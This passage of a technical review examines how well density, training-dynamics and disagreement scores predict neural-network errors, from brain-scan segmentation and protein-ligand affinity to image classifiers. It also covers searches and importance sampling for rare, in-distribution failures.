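A similar failure occurred with the brain scans, where it would be more dangerous. The task model marks each pixel of a scan slice as tumour or not tumour. With a density model trained on unaltered scans, many of the predictions with the highest likelihoods had relative errors of 1 or more. In these cases, the task model had often missed the tumour entirely. The density model gave these empty outlines high likelihoods because they are very simple and because most pixels in any correct outline are not tumour. Slices with low likelihoods mostly had small errors, the reverse of what the method requires.

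To fix this, the researchers replaced the background pixels with weak random noise when training the density model, but not when computing certificates. Most of the empty or completely misplaced outlines then had low likelihoods. This worked because the researchers knew which pixels were background. What to replace is less obvious in a humidity map or a fluid flow, where every pixel is part of the answer.

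The brain experiment also comes closest to counting hard in-distribution samples. Ten of the test patients had the same kind of tumour and scan as the training patients. For this group, the researchers set the error threshold at the 90th percentile, so about a tenth of the slices should have large errors. They report 0.3% of slices as missed failures and 32.2% as false alarms. If exactly a tenth had large errors, the method caught 97% of them and flagged about 42% of all slices.

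With a lower certificate threshold, which flags fewer slices, missed failures rose to 2.8% and false alarms fell to 18.5%. By the same calculation, the method then flagged about 26% of the slices and caught 72% of the worst tenth. Flagging the same number of slices at random would have caught 42% of the worst tenth at the higher threshold and 26% at the lower one, so the certificate caught two to three times as many as chance would.

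These estimates are rough. Neighbouring slices of one brain look alike, so the slices from ten patients provide far less information than the same number of independent slices would. The researchers also chose the certificate threshold after comparing the results on these test scans. Still, the errors were measured within the training distribution, and the ranking is useful, although a doctor would have to review two slices in five to find nearly all of the worst tenth.

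Across all four groups of scans, the method flagged 74.3% of the slices with relative errors of 1 or more. The slices it failed to flag included some where the outline missed the tumour entirely but the certificate was still high enough to pass.

### Protein–ligand complexes

*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* tests a related method on protein–ligand complexes, in which a small molecule, the ligand, sits in a pocket of a protein. Siddhartha Mishra is an author of both papers, so the study is not an independent replication. Unlike the original method, its density model learns only the structure of the complex, and the likelihood doesn't include any prediction. This kind of input likelihood failed on the mixed fluids.

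The data come from PDBbind, a collection of complexes with measured binding affinities (how tightly the ligand binds). The researchers trained the density model on 10,510 complexes, set aside 1,167 similar ones for validation, and held out seven entire protein families. They also used CASF2016, a standard benchmark, after removing training complexes that resembled those in it. The task model was GEMS, a separate network trained on the same 10,510 complexes to predict affinity.

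Across eight of the nine test sets, a set's median log-likelihood had a correlation of −0.88 with GEMS's average error on that set. With only eight points, the standard 95% interval is wide, from about −0.98 to −0.46. As in the fluid tests, the correlation compares whole groups, most of them outside the training distribution.

The ninth set contained complexes of carbonic anhydrases, a family of enzymes. The density model gave these complexes higher likelihoods than its training data, even though that data included no proteins from this family. Their ligands have fewer atoms than those in the other sets, so this looks like another case of the likelihood paradox. The researchers left the family out when they compared likelihoods with the errors of GEMS, so the −0.88 describes only the sets whose likelihoods matched their expectations.

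For individual complexes, the study fitted five exponential curves and found that 75.8% of the errors lay within the resulting bounds, with 8.8% above and 15.4% below. The curves were fitted to up to 500 complexes from each set, so many of the complexes counted had also been used to set the bounds. Each error is also divided by the variance of the affinities in its set, so an error of 1 counts as 1 in a set with variance 1 but as 0.25 in a set with variance 4. This scaling may explain some of the apparent differences in difficulty between sets. The study gives no separate correlation between likelihood and error for the validation set, the only set that follows the training distribution.

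Complexes in the validation set had slightly lower likelihoods than those in the training set, even though the researchers had split the two sets at random. This supports using new samples to fit the thresholds and the error curve in the wave experiments.

The study also gives a mathematical limit on how common large errors can be, assuming that a sample's error never exceeds some increasing function of its negative log-likelihood, L. If L has standard deviation σ, at most a share σ²/α² of the training distribution can have an error above the function's value at α beyond the average L. That share is 25% for α = 2σ, and reducing it to 1% requires α = 10σ. The result depends heavily on this assumption, and the experiments are supposed to test whether errors rise as likelihood falls.

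The researchers used the 18 path features to address the paradox. Some measure how far the path wanders from a direct route. Others measure how strong and uneven the pushes along it are, how sharply those pushes differ between nearby points, and how closely changes in the atoms' positions go with changes in their types. The researchers expected paths through unfamiliar regions to be longer and less regular, because the diffusion model has learned little about those regions. Likelihood was still the most informative single feature.

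Using all 19 path features, the researchers estimated whether a complex looked more like the training data or the held-out family. The AUROC was 0.951 for the carbonic anhydrases that likelihood alone had misjudged. Across eight test sets, excluding the validation set, it ranged from 0.639 to 0.963 and averaged 0.836. Simple detectors based on the internal features of GEMS averaged 0.779, and Rate-In averaged 0.576. But on a family of transporter proteins, the simple detectors scored 0.919 and the path features 0.639.

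The study calls its method unsupervised, and the diffusion model does train without affinities. But the final classifier needs examples from the held-out set, because it fits one density to those complexes and another to the training complexes. An engineer looking for unknown failures would not have such examples. The simple detectors used only training complexes, which puts them at a disadvantage, although the study partly compensates by reporting the best of five detectors for each set.

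The researchers tested whether the 18 features separate one protein family from the training data, not whether they predict GEMS's errors. A complex from an unfamiliar family can be easy to predict, as the Brownian flows were for the fluid network, so features that are better at detecting unfamiliar complexes aren't necessarily better at predicting errors.

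## What studies of existing datasets show about density and difficulty

Labelled photo datasets allow a wider test of whether hard samples lie where training data are sparse, because many researchers have trained classifiers on the same images and scored each one's difficulty. Density identifies many of the images that a classifier gets wrong, but mainly when researchers measure it on the trained network's internal representations. Density measured on the images themselves is a much weaker guide.

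### Density and training error inside a network

In *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks*, Ji, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) combined density with training error four years before Raonić and colleagues did. Their method applies to networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive signal unchanged and otherwise output zero. Each input turns some units on and leaves the rest off. All inputs with the same on-off pattern form a linear activation region, within which the network is a single linear function.

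If a region holds Nᵢ training samples, Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with probability 1 − δ, the true error rate there exceeds the error rate on those samples by at most √(ln(2/δ)/2Nᵢ). For 100 samples and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.14. For one sample it is 1.36, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1, and for none it is infinite. In a deep network, nearly every test image falls in a region without training samples, so the inequality is useless in this form.

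Ji and colleagues therefore let every training sample count towards every region. Its weight depends on H, the number of units that are on in one pattern and off in the other:

$$k=\exp\!\left(-\frac{H^2}{2\rho^2}\right)$$

With ρ = 16, a value they often used, a training sample that differs in 16 units counts 61% as much as one in the region itself, and a sample that differs in 48 units counts 1%. The total weight around a region h, as a share of the total over all regions, is its density P(h). A similarly weighted sum of the training errors gives a smoothed error R̂(h). If R(h) is the expected value of this smoothed error and N is the number of training samples, then with probability 1 − δ

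$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+\frac{1}{P(h)}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Halving the density doubles the second term. An image gets a low bound if its region contains many training samples and the network classifies them correctly.

This density is a probability over on-off patterns, not per unit of volume, so it stays the same when the images are described in different coordinates, as long as the network's units respond to each image as before. The method therefore avoids Le Lan and Dinh's objection to density, although someone still has to choose ρ and which layers' units to count.

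The bound doesn't guarantee anything about the error on a particular image. Smoothing mixes in errors from other regions, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not approach a region's true error even with unlimited data. Hoeffding's inequality also applies only if the network doesn't depend on the samples, but the researchers trained it on them. The bounds are also far above 1, the highest possible error rate. With only 100 units there are 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, and a pattern of average density gets a bound of about 10²⁸. Ji and colleagues take the logarithm and use it only to rank images.

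In practice they count only the units in the last ReLU layer. They choose ρ and δ by checking how well the ranking separates right from wrong predictions on 7,500 labelled validation images, far more than the 64 samples that Raonić and colleagues use for fitting. Once these values are set, new images can be ranked without labels.

### Discarding the least reliable predictions

Ji and colleagues trained two standard image networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, five times each on CIFAR-10 and five times each on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They ranked the 10,000 in-distribution test images by the bound, discarded those above a threshold, measured the accuracy on the rest and averaged that accuracy over thresholds. AUROC here measures how well a score separates misclassified images from correctly classified ones.

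| Dataset and network | Accuracy, all images | Average accuracy, filtered by bound | Average accuracy, filtered by entropy | AUROC, bound | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, image density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 92.0% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 0.907 | 0.914 | 0.520 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 90.8% | 98.3% | 98.4% | 0.889 | 0.890 | 0.577 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 70.4% | 90.4% | 89.5% | 0.864 | 0.856 | 0.622 |
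| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 72.9% | 90.2% | 91.6% | 0.827 | 0.859 | 0.630 |

The largest gain, 20 points, came from VGG16 on CIFAR-100. A perfect ranking of the same predictions would have averaged about 95%, so the bound gave roughly four fifths of the possible improvement. But the average includes thresholds that discard most of the images. Discarding only the worst tenth could raise accuracy from 70.4% to at most 78%.

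Entropy, the spread of the classifier's own class probabilities, did as well as the bound and takes almost no computation. The bound's advantage is that it doesn't require class probabilities. A network that predicts a temperature field doesn't produce them, so an engineer can't use entropy there. Ji and colleagues point out this advantage but test the bound only on classifiers.

The last column comes from a residual flow, a model that estimates the density of the images without using the classifier. Its density estimates picked out the classifier's mistakes only slightly better than chance. The misclassified photographs therefore produced unusual patterns inside the network without being especially rare as pictures. The direction of cause is unclear, since an image may be hard because the training set contained few like it, or it may produce an unusual pattern because the network fails to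 identify its class.

It is also unclear how much the training error adds to density, because Ji and colleagues don't report a ranking by density alone. Networks of this size usually fit nearly all their training images, so the smoothed error is close to zero and density determines the ranking. In 17 of the 20 training runs, the smallest available δ worked best on the validation images. That choice gives density the most weight, or makes no difference if the training errors are practically zero.

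The paper's abstract extends the 20-point gain to test sets that include outsiders, but that gain was measured on the in-distribution tests above. For outsiders, the paper reports only how well each score separates one dataset from another. With networks trained on CIFAR-10, the bound had an AUROC of about 0.86 against CIFAR-100 images and 0.89 to 0.92 against house numbers. With networks trained on CIFAR-100, it had about 0.74 against CIFAR-10 and 0.80 against house numbers. Entropy was slightly worse on average. The flow had only 0.08 to 0.09 against house numbers, another instance of the likelihood paradox.

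The bound tended to be lower for CIFAR-100 classes that resemble CIFAR-10 classes, such as other mammals and vehicles. This shows that the score follows visual familiarity, and Ji and colleagues take it as a good sign. However, the network has no correct class for these images, so a low bound would lead the user to trust a wrong prediction.

### Confidence where data are sparse

Ji and colleagues suggested replacing the on-off patterns with density in a continuous space. *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) does something close to this by measuring the average distance from an image to its nearest neighbours, using features from the network's second-to-last layer. It finds that confidence is miscalibrated in sparse regions, so predictions made with 90% confidence are not right 90% of the time. More accurate networks tended to have more of this "proximity bias",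 and several transformers had more of it than convolutional networks.

*Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (2025) isolates the effect of density by comparing groups of samples with similar confidence but different density. It also proves an upper limit on proximity bias for locally calibrated models (those whose confidence matches their accuracy within each neighbourhood). This makes a better case for using density than the comparison with entropy does. Suppose a classifier is 90% confident about two images, but is right less often about images like the one in the sparser region. Ranking by confidence would treat the two as equally safe, but density could distinguish them.

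### Variance of gradients

Agarwal, D’souza and Hooker (2022), in *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients*, leave density out altogether. Their score measures how much each pixel's influence on the prediction changes during training. At each of K saved checkpoints, they compute the gradient S of one class score with respect to every pixel, averaged over the colour channels. They then take the standard deviation of each pixel's gradient across the checkpoints and average it over the N pixels:

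$$\text{VoG}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sqrt{\frac1K\sum_{t=1}^{K}\big(S_{t,i}-\mu_i\big)^2}$$

Here μᵢ is the pixel's average gradient. A pixel with gradients of 1, 3 and 5 at three checkpoints contributes 1.63, and one that stays at 3 contributes nothing. Finally, they rescale the scores within each class, so the result shows how unusual an image is for its class but can't show whether cats are harder than ships.

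In a toy problem with two clusters of points, the points near the boundary between the classes got the highest scores. A point can be in a sparse region without being difficult, because one on the side of its cluster farthest from the boundary has few neighbours but is easy to classify.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the score on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Their networks classified 89.6%, 66.9% and 76.7% of the test images correctly, respectively. On all three datasets, the error rate was highest among the 10% of test images with the highest scores. Many of these images had cluttered backgrounds, partly hidden objects or unusual camera angles.

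The separation on ImageNet was small, however. The plotted error rates run from about 22% to 27%, with an average of 23%, so the top tenth by score would contain only about 12% of the errors. With checkpoints from only the last three passes through the data, the range widened to roughly 15% to 28%. Most of that improvement is in finding easy images. The corresponding CIFAR-100 plot covers a much wider range.

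The choice of checkpoints matters because the relationship between score and error rate reverses during training. Images with high scores had lower error rates than the rest in the first three passes, but higher ones in the last three. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to easy images dominating the early updates and difficult images dominating the late ones. A user who chooses checkpoints from too early in training could discard the reliable predictions and keep the unreliable ones.

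The score can be computed for a new photograph without the true label, by using the gradient of the predicted class. On ImageNet test images, this version still separated the top and bottom tenths. It requires checkpoints from training, though three are enough, so someone who has only the finished network can't use it. For a network that predicts fields, an engineer would also have to choose an output to replace the class score.

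Agarwal and colleagues also compared the score with nine ways of detecting corrupted handwritten digits. The score had an average AUROC of 0.854, behind two methods that train an extra network to reconstruct images. A simple density estimate reached 0.575.

### Laplace Sample Information

In *Laplace Sample Information*, Kaiser, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) measure how much removing one sample from the training set changes the trained network. They train once with the sample and once without it. Each run gives every weight a single value, so they use the Laplace approximation to place a bell curve around that value. The curve's width depends on how sharply the loss rises when the weight moves. The sample's score is how much the curves from the two runs differ, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

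Kaiser and colleagues mostly treat the weights as independent, which reduces the score to a sum over them:

$$\text{LSI}=\frac12\sum_k\left[\frac{(\theta_k-\theta'_k)^2}{s_k'^2}+\frac{s_k^2}{s_k'^2}-1-\ln\frac{s_k^2}{s_k'^2}\right]$$

θ is a weight's trained value, s is the width of its curve, and primes mark values from the training run without the sample. If removing the sample moves one weight by 0.1 and leaves the width at 0.5, that weight contributes 0.02.

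Scoring all of CIFAR-10 this way would take 50,000 retrainings. Kaiser and colleagues instead run every image through a fixed, pretrained network and retrain only a small network on the resulting features, which is at least a thousand times faster. On 400 images, the resulting ranking had a 0.93 correlation with the ranking from retraining a full convolutional network.

Most images in each dataset had low scores, and a few had high ones. On CIFAR-10, the lowest-scoring birds and planes appear against blue sky, while the highest-scoring birds include ostriches photographed from the front. When the researchers cut CIFAR-10 to a fifth of its size, the scores rose about tenfold. So the score reflects how much similar data the training set contains, although computing it doesn't involve estimating density.

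To see whether the score tracks difficulty, the researchers divided CIFAR-10 into thirds by score and trained a separate small network on each. The network trained on the lowest third fitted its images almost perfectly, while the one trained on the highest third fitted its own poorly. The network trained on the middle third was the most accurate on new images. A high score therefore marks a sample as hard to learn, but collecting more such samples won't necessarily improve a model.

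This score does need the true label, because it measures the effect of training on an image together with its label. An engineer could use it to audit her solved training cases, but not to screen 10,000 new designs whose answers she doesn't know.

### How well the scores agree

Most established difficulty scores also need the label. One counts how often a network forgets an image, meaning it classifies the image correctly and later gets it wrong. AUM takes the gap between the labelled class's score and the highest score among the other classes, and averages it over training. EL2N measures the size of the error in the predicted probabilities. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024) groups such methods by whether they track margins, uncertainty, loss, gradients or forgetting.

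Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Difficulty-based Sample Weighting with a Universal Difficulty Measure*, propose a common standard: a sample's expected loss, averaged over many possible training sets. They argue that it captures noise, class imbalance, distance from the class boundary and uncertainty together. For one common loss, if a sample's margin varies between training sets like a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its expected loss is

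$$e^{-\mu+\sigma^2/2}$$

A sample with μ = 3 and σ = 2 lies farther from the boundary on average than one with μ = 2 and σ = 1, but its expected loss is higher (0.37 versus 0.22). Scarcity also affects difficulty. When Zhou and colleagues made the largest class in CIFAR-10 ten times the size of the smallest, the small classes contained more samples with large errors.

*Diversity Without Labels* (2026) gives reasons not to rely on a single score. It compares a label-free feature with three difficulty scores, AUM, EL2N and forgetting. On the street scenes of Cityscapes, the 10% of images with the highest feature values were 0.63 standard deviations harder than average. On PASCAL VOC, the relation reversed, and the lowest 10% were up to 0.80 standard deviations harder. CIFAR-10 showed little or no relation. The comparison leaves out one further task because the three difficulty scores disagreed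 with each other there. A label-free warning sign that works on one dataset may therefore need to be checked against known answers before it is used on another.

*Anatomy of a failure* (2026) averages several scores, including forgetting, EL2N and variance of gradients, because a single score may reflect membership of a particular subgroup rather than difficulty. The average is probably steadier, but by design it is high for mislabelled, ill-posed and atypical images, so it can't show why an image is hard.

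Disagreement between networks is another signal that requires no labels. In *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022) trained ten networks, averaged their class probabilities and computed the entropy of the result. An image's confusion score is this entropy averaged over training. CIFAR-10 test images had an average score of 0.36, and the networks classified 83% of them correctly. On three collections of similar photographs from other sources, the average scores were 0.54 to 0.64 and the accuracies were 57% to 71%. Most of the drop in accuracy came from images with high scores.

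Errors with low confusion scores are harder to catch. Şimşek and colleagues describe photographs of planes over the sea, which share their background with ships. When all ten networks classify such a plane as a ship, the confusion score is low because the networks agree. Density may not reveal these errors either, because planes over the sea are rare among planes, but the ship photographs make sea backgrounds common.

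### Wrong labels among the hard samples

Şimşek and colleagues also mention a second explanation for confused networks' low scores, which is that the networks may be right and the labels wrong. Wrong labels are more common among a model's apparent failures than in the dataset as a whole, and their share grows as the model improves, so the list of failures becomes less informative about the model. Suppose 3% of labels are wrong and a classifier makes errors on 5% of the correctly labelled images. If it also appears to fail on every mislabelled image, apparent failures make up 7.85% of the dataset, and 38% of them are label errors. If a better classifier makes errors on only 2% of the correctly labelled images, that share rises to 61%.

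*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimated the share of wrong labels in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark built from images that earlier models got wrong. Its main estimates were 41% of the audited images by direct human judgement and 39% by a calibrated automated method. A stricter count, which required two automated judges to agree that a label was wrong, gave 23.2% on a sample of 598 images. The rate depends heavily on who judges, but all three estimates are too high to ignore.

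Difficulty scores pick up wrong labels for the same reason. In ImageNet's Australian terrier class, the images with high Laplace Sample Information included other breeds of dog. In a set of children's chest X-rays, the high-scoring images included a scan of an adult woman. When Kaiser and colleagues gave 10% of CIFAR-10 images random labels, the mislabelled images had much higher scores on average, and some scored higher than every correctly labelled image.

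Random label errors are easier to detect than human ones, so detection rates from random labels, such as those Maini and colleagues reported, may be too optimistic for real datasets. In a version of CIFAR-10 with real human labelling errors, the scores of mislabelled images rose less than with random labels. People mistake a dog on grass for a deer, not an aeroplane, so their errors contradict the rest of the data less sharply.

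Agarwal and colleagues shuffled 20% of the training labels and found that the scores of the affected images were distributed differently from those of the other images, with a p-value below 0.001. This is weak evidence that the score can find images with shuffled labels, because with 50,000 training images, a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations between the two groups' average scores would be enough to produce such a p-value.

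Someone therefore has to look at the hard samples before counting them against a model. For photographs, this means having people relabel them, ideally without seeing the original label or the model's prediction. In simulations, a solver run that didn't converge is the equivalent of a wrong label, and the engineer can repeat suspicious cases on a finer grid.

A model's answer can still be wrong after the label is corrected. On the 598 ImageNet-Hard images, accepting the classes that both judges named raised the reported score from 42.5% to 53.0%. The judges rejected the labels of 23.2% of the images, but the score rose by only 10.5 points, so the model still seems to have been wrong on many of the relabelled images.

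## Searching for failures with a model of the data

A ranking can only find failures among samples that someone already has. If the engineer's 10,000 designs happen to include none of the worst ones, sorting them won't help. The alternative is to search all possible inputs for one with a large error, while requiring that it stay probable under the training distribution:

$$\max_x\ \ell\big(y(x),\Psi(x)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \log p(x)\ge\tau$$

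Here y(x) is the correct answer for the input x, and τ is the minimum log-likelihood allowed. Without this minimum, the search could leave the training distribution and return an input that we have no reason to expect the network to handle well.

### Where to put the floor

Suppose the inputs follow a standard normal distribution and the error grows with the distance from zero. If the floor on the log density is too loose, say −13.4, the search returns 5 or −5, which are effectively outside the distribution because values that extreme occur only about once in 1.7 million draws. Tightening the floor to −1.04 makes the search return 0.5 or −0.5, which are easy samples, since 62% of the distribution has a larger error. A floor of −4.24 gives 2.58 or −2.58, where the hardest 1% begins.

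In this example, the error rises steadily as the likelihood falls, so the result always lies exactly on the floor. Raonić and colleagues hope for such a relation, but if it held perfectly, a search would add nothing to a ranking by likelihood. A search is more useful where inputs of similar likelihood have very different errors.

In high dimensions, there may be no good value for the density floor. All waves with K = 28 have the same density in terms of their 784 coefficients, so a search could set every coefficient to 1 or −1 without breaking the constraint. But the probability that the training recipe produces a wave with all its coefficients beyond ±0.9 is only 10⁻⁷⁸⁴. Constraining other quantities that hardly vary between real samples would help. For example, the mean square of the 784 coefficients nearly always lies between 0.30 and 0.37, but it is 1 when every coefficient is 1 or −1.

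### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) ran an early experiment on a distribution they knew exactly. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, better known as *Adversarial Spheres*, they trained networks to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or a concentric sphere of radius 1.3. The points were spread evenly over both spheres, so every point on a given sphere had the same density, and points anywhere else had none.

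One network was trained on 50 million points and then classified 20 million new ones without error. By the rule of three, its error rate was below 1.5 in 10 million with 95% confidence. The researchers then searched for errors by starting at a random point and taking small steps in the direction that increased the network's loss. After each step they rescaled the point to its original radius, which kept it on its sphere, so it stayed in distribution and its correct class never changed.

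The search found errors that the 20 million random points had missed. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error was 0.18, while the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that this closeness follows from the geometry. If any classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance d from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

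$$d\approx\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n}$$

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above which a bell curve has a share μ of its area. With n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 2.33/22.4, or 0.10. Cutting the error rate to one in a million only raises the limit to 0.21.

Errors are as far as possible from everything else when they all lie in one cap around a pole. But each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of only 1/√n, or 0.045, so nearly the whole sphere lies close to the equator. A cap with 1% of the area begins just 0.10 above it. In trained networks of three designs, the distances to errors were close to this limit.

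The search found errors that are in distribution but far rarer than the hardest 1% of samples. A search can show that failures exist without showing that they are common enough to matter. It can also miss failures. In fewer than 100 dimensions the search found no errors, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove there were none.

For a simpler network, a formula can show whether any errors exist. The network had none when trained on unlimited data. When it was trained on a million points, its estimated error rate was 10⁻¹¹ or lower, but more than half of its 500 coefficients were outside the range that a perfect classifier needs.

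The limit may explain little about errors on real data. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images, yet the average distance from an image to the nearest error was 6.59. An actual network got 0.7% wrong, and its errors were only 1.3 away, though geometry alone would have allowed them to be much farther. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, also concludes that the sphere result probably doesn't explain errors on real images by itself.

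### Searching inside a learned model of the data

Nobody has a formula for the distribution of handwritten letters or photographs, so searching it requires a model learned from data. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) used a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into an image. The paper treated the images the generator could produce as the data manifold, the thin region of image space where real images lie.

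Their search changes the code instead of the pixels. If z is the code of a real image with label y, dec is the generator and f is the classifier, they look for a small change ζ that maximises the classifier's loss:

$$\max_\zeta\ \mathcal L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\zeta_i|\le0.3$$

With learned generators, they also kept each of the ten numbers in the code between −2 and 2. This range serves the same purpose as the likelihood floor. If codes follow a standard normal distribution, about 63% of them fall within it, and the search would ignore the rest.

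They required the original label to remain the most probable under the true distribution. Since the true distribution is unknown, they trained a separate generator for each class and assumed that everything from the "5" generator was a 5.

Changes to the code altered recognisable features, such as the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. Ordinary adversarial examples change pixels directly to fool a classifier, and these changes usually look like random noise and take the image off the manifold. Stutz and colleagues found errors on the manifold much harder to obtain than ordinary adversarial examples. As they increased the training set from 250 images to 40,000, the search succeeded less often and the ordinary test error fell too. They conclude that errors on the manifold are generalisation errors, the kind that a search for hard in-distribution samples is meant to find.

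Stutz and colleagues have the strongest evidence for a synthetic set of letters, where they built the generator themselves and knew the manifold exactly. Their evidence is weaker for learned generators. They acknowledge that some of the results were not on the true manifold, including a misshapen A, and that most of the faces the search produced were not very realistic.

### Risky samples from a diffusion model

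Diffusion models produce much better images than the generators of 2018. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) use one in *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models* to create images that a classifier gets wrong but that still show the intended category. Their method, RiskyDiff, therefore has to increase both properties, which they call risk and conformity.

They start from a diffusion model that takes two CLIP embeddings as instructions. CLIP is a network that turns pictures and text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, in the same space. The first embedding comes from the name of the category, such as "cat". The second describes a picture of a cat, and they draw it from a Gaussian fitted to the embeddings of real validation images of cats. Both embeddings push the generated image towards a cat.

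To increase the risk, they first train a small network to predict from an embedding whether the classifier will make a mistake, and they keep drawing until it predicts one. They then steer the diffusion process itself. At each denoising step, they estimate what the finished image x̂ will look like and compute the score

$$S=\ell\big(f(\hat x),y\big)+\lambda\,h(\hat x)\cdot y_{\text{text}}$$

The first term is the classifier's loss on the intended category y. The second is large when the image's embedding, h(x̂), agrees with the category name's embedding. The search nudges the image in the direction that raises S, with strength s. A larger s makes the search more aggressive, and a larger λ puts more weight on conformity.

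Yu and colleagues tested RiskyDiff on CIFAR-100, ImageNet, PACS and NICO++. The last two contain pictures in several styles or settings. They used four classifiers for each collection and generated between 840 and 20,000 images per classifier. The table gives error rates for ResNet-50, one of two networks they used on all four collections. AdvDiffuser and AdvDiff are earlier diffusion methods. The last column shows how often three other classifiers got the same RiskyDiff images wrong.

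| Collection | Real held-out images | RiskyDiff | AdvDiffuser | AdvDiff | RiskyDiff images, other classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 21.6% | 78.5% | 77.3% | 44.1% | 61.0–62.5% |
| ImageNet | not given | 71.5% | 65.1% | 12.5% | 39.0–42.6% |
| PACS | 6.3% | 56.9% | 31.2% | 16.4% | 30.7–46.8% |
| NICO++ | 17.1% | 40.2% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 6.4–12.7% |

RiskyDiff's images produced the highest error rate for all 16 combinations of collection and classifier, though its lead over AdvDiffuser was often small. A high rate is evidence of classifier failures only if the images still show the right category, since a classifier that correctly recognises a tiger in an image labelled "cat" is also counted as wrong.

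On NICO++ with s = 0.1, ResNet-50 got only 6.9% of the generated images wrong, a lower error rate than on real photographs. Raising s to 50 increased the error rate to 73.8%, but above s = 20 the researchers noticed many more images that no longer showed their category. Raising λ from 0 to 0.1 at s = 10 lowered the error rate from 41.3% to 15.9%, again below the rate for real photographs. They chose λ = 0.0001 for every collection, with s = 20 for PACS and s = 10 for the rest.

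Their evidence that the images keep their category is mostly indirect. They show examples and describe looking through images by hand when choosing s and λ, but they don't report how many images people judged correct. They also retrained the classifiers with the generated images added, reasoning that wrong labels would do harm. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 78.4% to 79.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 82.9% to 85.1% on NICO++, whereas AdvDiffuser's images lowered it to 81.5% on NICO++. However, ordinary images from the same diffusion model, generated without searching for errors, also raised CIFAR-100 accuracy, to 79.4%. Retraining can also help even when a minority of the labels are wrong.

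The last column of the table seems more informative to me. On NICO++, the other classifiers put at least 87% of the images in the intended category, so most of the images probably show it. But these classifiers made fewer errors on them than on real photographs, which suggests that the images are not hard in general. The steering may have added faint patterns that mislead only ResNet-50, much as ordinary adversarial examples do, and a camera might never produce those patterns. On CIFAR-100, the other classifiers also misclassified about 60% of the images. Those images could be hard, or they could no longer show the intended category.

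Yu and colleagues also compared the generated images with real images that the classifier had misclassified. In every case, RiskyDiff's images were closer to the real ones than the two earlier methods' images were. The comparison is between whole collections, so it can't show that any one image is plausible. RiskyDiff sets no minimum likelihood for its samples, and its stated aim is to go beyond the coverage of existing datasets, so a risky sample may have the right category and still be out of distribution.

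### From finding failures to estimating how common they are

Importance sampling also looks where failures seem likely, but it keeps track of how much it has favoured those places. If p(x) is the probability of an input under the training distribution and q(x) is the probability of choosing it for a check, each failure counts with the weight p(x)/q(x):

$$P(\text{failure})=\mathbb E_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf 1[\text{failure at }x]\right]$$

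Suppose 80 of the engineer's 100 bad designs are among the 500 with the lowest certificates. She runs the solver on 100 designs drawn at random from those 500 and on another 100 from the remaining 9,500. A design in the low group has p = 1/10,000 and q = ½ × 1/500, so its weight is 0.1. A design in the other group has a weight of 1.9. She can expect 16 failures in the low group, which add 16 × 0.1/200 = 0.8% to the estimated failure rate, or 80 bad designs out of 10,000.

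There is an 81% chance that she finds none of the other 20 bad designs and reports a total of about 80. If she finds one, it counts for 95 designs and her estimate rises to about 175. The estimate is therefore right on average but usually too low. Because she chose the sampling probabilities herself, a poor certificate makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025, first released in 2024), Wu and Hilton applied the idea to small language models. They estimated how often a model would predict a particular token, a word or piece of a word, when its input came from a given distribution. They specified eight input distributions exactly, such as random hexadecimal characters or "He screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation, so, as with the spheres, they didn't need a density model.

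The tokens tested had true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, measured on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model. With that many random inputs, even the most common of these tokens would usually not appear.

Both of their importance sampling methods use a distribution of the form

$$q(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{s(x)/T}$$

where s(x) measures how strongly the input favours the target token. This is a softer version of the constrained search. A high temperature T keeps q close to the original distribution, and a low one pursues the target at the cost of less probable inputs. One method adjusts the probability of each input token separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time, and can therefore find combinations of tokens that only work together.

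An alternative, activation extrapolation, runs the model on ordinary inputs, records its internal activations and extends their distribution into the tail, without searching for an input that produces the target. The better version splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent, which turns 65,000 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. A simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

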